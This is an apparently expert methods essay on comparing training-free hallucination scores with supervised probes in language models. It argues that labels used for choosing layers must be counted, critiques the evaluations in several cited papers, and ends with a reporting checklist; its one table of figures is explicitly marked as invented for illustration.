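A supervised probe learns from labels, so it isn't surprising when it beats a training-free score that uses none. But a training-free score also uses labels if its layer was chosen by searching on labelled data, and papers rarely count those labels. Users need to know which method works better with the number of labels they have, whether that is none, fifty or several thousand.

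### Earlier disputes about uncounted labels

The same argument has come up in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out that researchers using SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, typically trained on 1,000 labelled images but tuned their settings on a validation set of about 7,000. Anyone with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the supervised baseline as carefully as the new methods, the gap between them shrank.

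Research on domain generalisation, where a model is trained on some kinds of data and tested on another, had a similar problem with model selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It compared rules that use only the training domains with an "oracle" rule that uses validation data from the test domain. Given equal tuning, plain training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods.

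Researchers were describing language models as learning from a handful of examples, even though they had chosen the prompt using a much larger labelled set. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) chose prompts using only the handful and did barely better than picking one at random. Picking a layer for a hallucination score is easier, since there are only a few dozen candidates and neighbouring layers behave alike, but any labels used to pick it still count as labels the method used.

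### The protocol

1. Fix the label budget $n$. It includes every label that trains weights or chooses a layer, token, sign, constant, threshold or stopping time.
2. Run the language model once and store what both methods need. Give them the same answers, the same correctness labels, and the same candidate layers and tokens.
3. Draw $n$ labelled answers and let each method choose its settings on those alone. Cross-validate the probe's layer and regularisation, then retrain it on all $n$ at the chosen settings. A fixed formula has nothing to train, so its AUROC on the $n$ answers is enough to rank the candidates.
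4. Repeat the third step for many draws of $n$ labels, and freeze the resulting detectors.
5. Open the test set once and evaluate all of them.
6. Apply the same frozen detectors to a dataset that played no part in any choice.

The whole evaluation, including every repeated draw, should be in one script before anyone opens the test set, so that nobody changes anything after seeing the results of some draws. All answers to a question must also stay on the same side of the train/test split, because a probe that trains on the true answer and is tested on the false one has already seen the topic.

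The intervals have to reflect variation in both the draw of labels and the choice of test questions. To include both, one can bootstrap the test questions for each draw of labels and take the interval from the pooled differences between the two methods' AUROCs. Dividing the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of draws would make the interval far too narrow, because the draws reuse the same texts.

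Cross-validation gives coarse AUROC estimates when there are few labels. With 20 balanced labels and five folds, each fold holds two hallucinated and two correct answers. That makes four pairs, so without ties the fold's AUROC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Repeating the cross-validation with different folds helps a little, but it may be better to fix the probe's layer in advance and use the labels to train its weights.

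Every training-free score should have three results: one with a rule fixed in advance, one with settings chosen on $n$ labels, and one at the oracle layer, marked as unattainable. The gap between the fixed-rule and $n$-label results shows how much the labels helped. The gap between the $n$-label and oracle results shows how much a better selection rule could still help. A probe's oracle-layer result should be reported too, because comparing one method at its best layer with another at a chosen layer mixes the effect of the method with the effect of layer selection.

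### Probes with few labels

A single probe result at several thousand labels leaves out the range where a training-free score has the best chance. A simple model shows why the size matters. Suppose the hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers vary equally in $d$ independent directions, with standard deviation 1 in each, and the two group means are $\delta$ apart. A basic probe takes the line between the average hallucinated answer and the average correct answer, estimated from $n/2$ labels each. Errors in those averages add about $4d/n$ to the squared length of the line, all of it pointing in useless directions, so

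$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\delta^2+4d/n)}}\right).$$

For $\delta=2$, a probe trained on unlimited labels scores 0.92. With $d=4{,}096$, the probe scores only 0.56 when trained on 50 labels and 0.73 when trained on 1,000. With $d=20$, it scores 0.88 when trained on 50 labels. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but most of their variation may lie in far fewer directions, so only an experiment can show which case applies.

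The experiments suggest that probes often need few labels. *PARALLAX* trained probes on between 25 labels and the full training set, with ten random draws at each size. On TruthfulQA, its own probe DRIFT and the single-layer probe SAPLMA came close to their best results with 250 labels. On HaluBench, the best method did about as well with 20 labels, the smallest size tested, as with more. A difference that a probe can find from 20 examples must lie along one of the hidden states' dominant directions. It could be as superficial as wording, since comparing the answer texts alone reaches 0.77 on HaluBench.

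*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a method designed to need few labels. It adds a single vector to the model's hidden states to push truthful and hallucinated answers apart. The method starts from 32 labelled answers, then assigns provisional labels to unlabelled ones and trains on those too. A score whose layer was chosen with 50 labelled answers should therefore be compared with trained methods that may need no more labels than that. The comparison should count every label used on both sides, so a method that trains on 32 labels and uses another 100 to choose its layer has used 132 in total.

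### A sample report with invented numbers

The figures in this table are made up. Scores A and B are both training-free. Score A's AUROC hardly changes with the layer, while Score B's has a narrow peak away from the default layer. The test set has about 2,000 answers. Brackets show 95 per cent intervals over repeated draws, and the oracle column uses the probe trained on 1,000 labels.

| Method | Fixed rule, 0 labels | 50 labels | 1,000 labels | Oracle layer (unattainable) | New dataset, frozen after 1,000 labels |
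|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.70 (0.68–0.72) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Score B | 0.56 | 0.72 (0.58–0.78) | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Probe | Not possible | 0.66 (0.56–0.74) | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Score A is best without labels, Score B is best with 50 labels, and the probe is best with 1,000. The ranking at 50 labels is uncertain. Suppose the difference between Score B and the probe averages 0.06, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17. Then it is unclear which is better, and a cautious user might prefer Score A, which can't do badly because of an unlucky choice of layer. On the new dataset, Score A is best again.

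The same experiment can favor either method if the two are compared under unequal conditions. Score B at its oracle layer beats a probe trained on 50 labels by 0.11, but a probe trained on 1,000 labels beats Score B at its default layer by 0.30.

### The same attention maps with and without training

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* comes close to a controlled comparison because it applies the Attention Score and several probes to the same attention maps. The researchers used six question-answering datasets, had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was correct, and used 80 per cent of the answers for training and 20 per cent for testing.

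The Attention Score and the AttnLogDet probe both use one number per attention head, the log-determinant of its attention map. The Attention Score adds these numbers up, while AttnLogDet is a logistic regression that learns a separate weight for each head.

The paper's own method, LapEigvals, also changes the probe's inputs. It treats the attention map as a graph whose edges are the attention weights between tokens, and computes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. This matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each entry is the average attention a token receives from itself and later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself. If a token gives itself 0.4 and receives 0.2 and 0.3 from the two tokens after it, its entry is $0.9/3-0.4=-0.1$. The probe's inputs are the largest entries from every head.

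The main results table lists the Attention Score summed over all layers. Its best single layer, given in an appendix, does better on every dataset for the two models below. The averages over the six datasets are:

| Model | Attention Score, all layers | Attention Score, best layer | AttnLogDet, best layer | AttnLogDet, all layers | LapEigvals, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.545 | 0.602 | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
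| Phi-3.5 | 0.542 | 0.610 | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.821 |

In the main table, AttnLogDet leads the Attention Score by 0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B. About 0.06 of this lead disappears when the Attention Score uses its best layer. Training weights for the heads at a single layer accounts for another 0.09, and using all layers accounts for the remaining 0.06. For Phi-3.5, the lead of 0.25 splits into 0.07, 0.12 and 0.06, in the same order. Switching from log-determinants to Laplacian eigenvalues adds only another 0.03 for either model.

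So labels matter most here, but how much depends on what one holds fixed. Reading all layers lowers the untrained score and raises the trained probe. The likely reason is the dilution and cancelling that affect any plain average, whereas a probe can ignore some heads and reverse others. In Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 80 per cent of individual heads gave significantly different log-determinants for correct and hallucinated answers, yet the sum over all heads had an AUROC of 0.532. (With nearly 8,000 questions, even tiny differences are significant, so cancellation may be only part of the explanation.)

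The paper describes no validation split. The researchers kept the best layer for each single-layer method and the best of five values for the number of eigenvalues, apparently based on test results, so the single-layer columns are probably oracle results for both the score and the probe. This selection should inflate results only slightly on the larger datasets. TruthfulQA has at most 163 test answers, but leaving it out changes neither the gain from training nor the gain from using all layers by more than 0.015. The paper's claim that probes on all layers always beat those on a single layer is slightly too strong, because AttnLogDet falls from 0.763 to 0.755 with all layers for Phi-3.5 on TruthfulQA.

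The paper shades the Attention Score grey as not directly comparable because it needs no labels. That is fair, but a fuller comparison would include probes trained on fewer labels. The probes used up to about 6,400 labelled answers on TriviaQA, and the paper reports no results for 50 or 500. An intermediate version, which uses labels only to give each head a plus or minus sign, would also be worth testing. It might achieve much of the probes' gain with far fewer labels than learning a full set of weights requires.

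The paper also tested its probes on datasets they weren't trained on. AttnLogDet trained on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B beat the Attention Score over all layers on each of the other five datasets, by 0.24 on NQOpen but only 0.03 on TruthfulQA. A stronger baseline would be the Attention Score at the layer chosen on TriviaQA, the first. That layer was also the best one on NQOpen and SQuAD, where it scored about 0.61 and 0.57, against 0.79 and 0.74 for the transferred probe. The probe's lead therefore isn't limited to data like its training set. LapEigvals transferred less well to TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.522, slightly below the untrained score's 0.541, although that gap is too small to be meaningful with so few test answers.

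### What PARALLAX's baselines received

*PARALLAX* compares 22 detectors and concludes that label-free methods are near chance on HaluBench, while supervised probes work. The probes DRIFT and SAPLMA each averaged 0.879 over twelve models. The researchers strengthened the evaluation by fixing the probes' settings before opening the HaluBench and RAGTruth test data, and by comparing every method with a text-only control.

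The twelve-model average can't be compared with the label-free results, however, because most of those come from Llama-3.3-70B alone. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether sampled answers contradict one another, is the only external label-free method tested on all twelve models, and it averaged 0.557. The table below covers only Llama-3.3-70B on HaluBench. INSIDE is the EigenScore method.

| Method | Uses hallucination labels | Layers | AUROC |
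|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Yes | Four fixed depths | 0.91 |
| DRIFT-concat | Yes | Three fixed depths | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | One, cross-validated on labels | 0.91 |
| SEPs | Yes | Not stated | 0.67 |
| ACT | Yes | Not stated | 0.62 |
| MIND | No | Not stated | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | No | Not stated | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | No | Not stated | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | No | Two fixed depths | 0.31 |

An AUROC of 0.67 is about three standard errors above chance (0.5) on 100 balanced texts, and more than six on 500. The paper's text gives a range of 0.49 to 0.62 for MIND, HaloScope, ACT, SEPs and HalluShift on HaluBench, but three of the five have 0.67 in the results table.

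The introduction lists ACT and SEPs among the label-free methods, but the cost table marks both as trained with labels. As implemented here, ACT is a logistic regression on concatenated hidden states from several layers. DRIFT-concat fits the same description but scores 0.29 higher. This difference must come from the choice of layers or tokens, scaling, or another implementation detail, and it is larger than the gap between the supervised probes and the best label-free baselines.

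The paper also treats the signs of the scores unequally. It leaves HalluShift's 0.31 unreversed in the table, without comment. But when one of its own methods scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, it added a note saying that the direction was inverted and giving the reversed value, 0.73. A fair comparison would leave both scores as they are or choose both signs using labelled training data.

INSIDE's result is the hardest to interpret. The paper doesn't give the layer or token used for it. The methods section refers to several sampled responses, but according to an appendix, all generation was greedy, meaning the model always picked its most likely next token. Repeated greedy answers are identical, so EigenScore would have no disagreement to measure. The appendix can't be right for every method, because another detector in the paper depends on variation between samples and reaches 0.82 on HaluBench.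 It could still be right for INSIDE, whose AUROC is 0.50 on four of the six datasets.

The labels may also not match the samples. PARALLAX describes the HaluBench responses as freely generated, but the set has exactly 250 hallucinated and 250 correct ones. Twelve models answering for themselves would be unlikely to all make exactly 250 errors, so the responses probably came with the benchmark. If so, INSIDE sampled the model's own answers while the labels described responses from another source, as in Aiersilan's test.

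Aiersilan's comparison is uneven because it uses the best layer for the probes but only the final layer for EigenScore. The best layer appears to be the one with the highest AUROC on test items, although a tenth of the data was reserved for validation. Aiersilan also mentions splitting the items by class but not by question, so a question's true answer may have been in the training set and its false answer in the test set.

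Comparing against a baseline with a weak default setting is as unfair as hidden tuning. If a researcher tunes a new probe's layer but leaves the baseline at a layer its inventors never recommended, the gap between the two includes the effect of the baseline's bad setting. This problem is easier to overlook than tuning on the test set, because the researcher can truthfully say that they didn't change the baseline.

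A test split of 20 per cent of HaluBench would contain 100 texts, for which Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval more than twice as wide as the one PARALLAX publishes for DRIFT, a supervised method. The published width fits all 500 texts, and the interval for TruthfulQA also fits the full dataset. The AUROCs may therefore come from cross-validated predictions on all the data, which would be legitimate but isn't what the paper describes. In a separate table of transfer results, DRIFT trained and tested on HaluBench scores only 0.804, and the paper doesn't explain the difference from 0.915. Even 0.804 beats every label-free method in the comparison, so the ranking on HaluBench probably holds, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

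### Detectors on shared answers

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed more of the protocol. They ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models, and gave every detector the same generated answers, the same five extra samples and the same correctness labels. The labels describe each model's own answers, so the EigenScore results don't have the mismatch in Aiersilan's data. They used 60 per cent of each dataset for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing.

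On eight question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.810 and EigenScore's was 0.620. Across eight task types and four models, EigenScore scored higher than SAPLMA in only four of the 32 comparisons. One was mathematics with Qwen3-14B (0.820 against 0.772), and the other three were code generation. The code results are weak evidence because one of the two code datasets, HumanEval, has 164 problems, with about 33 in the test split.

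Li and colleagues didn't run EigenScore with its original settings. They used five samples where Chen and colleagues used ten, and a sampling temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The default representation was an average over the answer's tokens, and the main description doesn't give EigenScore's layer. Any of these changes could have lowered or raised the result. Reporting a fixed-rule result with the original settings alongside one tuned on the training and validation labels would show how much of the 0.19 gap is due to settings.

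The signs of the scores also need checking. More than 30 of the AUROCs in the main table are between 0.50 and 0.52, and none is below 0.50. Detectors near chance should fall below 0.50 about as often as above it. Most likely, the evaluation reversed any score whose AUROC was below 0.50. If so, the weakest detectors gained the most, and the table slightly understates the good probes' lead.

The results for MIND show how much an implementation can matter. MIND trains a network on the model's hidden states without hallucination labels. In PARALLAX, it scored 0.51 on RAGTruth and SAPLMA scored 0.46. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, MIND ranged from 0.629 to 0.837 on the same dataset and SAPLMA from 0.703 to 0.780, with MIND ahead for both Qwen models. PARALLAX used a reimplementation of MIND that derives its training targets from an entropy threshold, though its discussion mentions a re-run with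 corrected official code. The answers and labels also differed between the studies, and since SAPLMA's scores changed as much as MIND's, the data must account for a large part of the change. PARALLAX's suggestion that RAGTruth is unsolved for detectors of this kind therefore looks premature. HaloScope, by contrast, was weak in both studies.

Li and colleagues used a single random seed and report no intervals in their main table. That table also doesn't include results at smaller label budgets, so readers can't tell from it how many labels SAPLMA needs to outperform EigenScore. That experiment would be easy to add using their stored answers and hidden states.

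### Reporting checklist

A paper that compares a training-free score with a supervised probe should report:

- the number of labels each method used, split into labels for weights, settings and thresholds;
- the source of the answers and labels, and whether the model under test wrote the answers itself;
- the layers, tokens, signs and constants that each method could choose from, with the layer numbering;
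- the rule that made each choice, and the data it used;
- for each baseline, whether the code is official or rewritten, and any departure from the original settings;
- the score's AUROC with a rule fixed in advance, with settings chosen on $n$ labels, and at the oracle layer, with the oracle marked as unattainable;
- the probe's AUROC at the same values of $n$, including some below 100, and at its own oracle layer;
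- intervals for the difference between the methods, over repeated draws of labels and test questions;
- AUROCs below 0.5 as they came out;
- results for answer length and for the answer text alone;
- results on a dataset that no one used for training or choosing settings, with everything frozen;
- the number of times anyone evaluated on the test set, and what changed afterwards.
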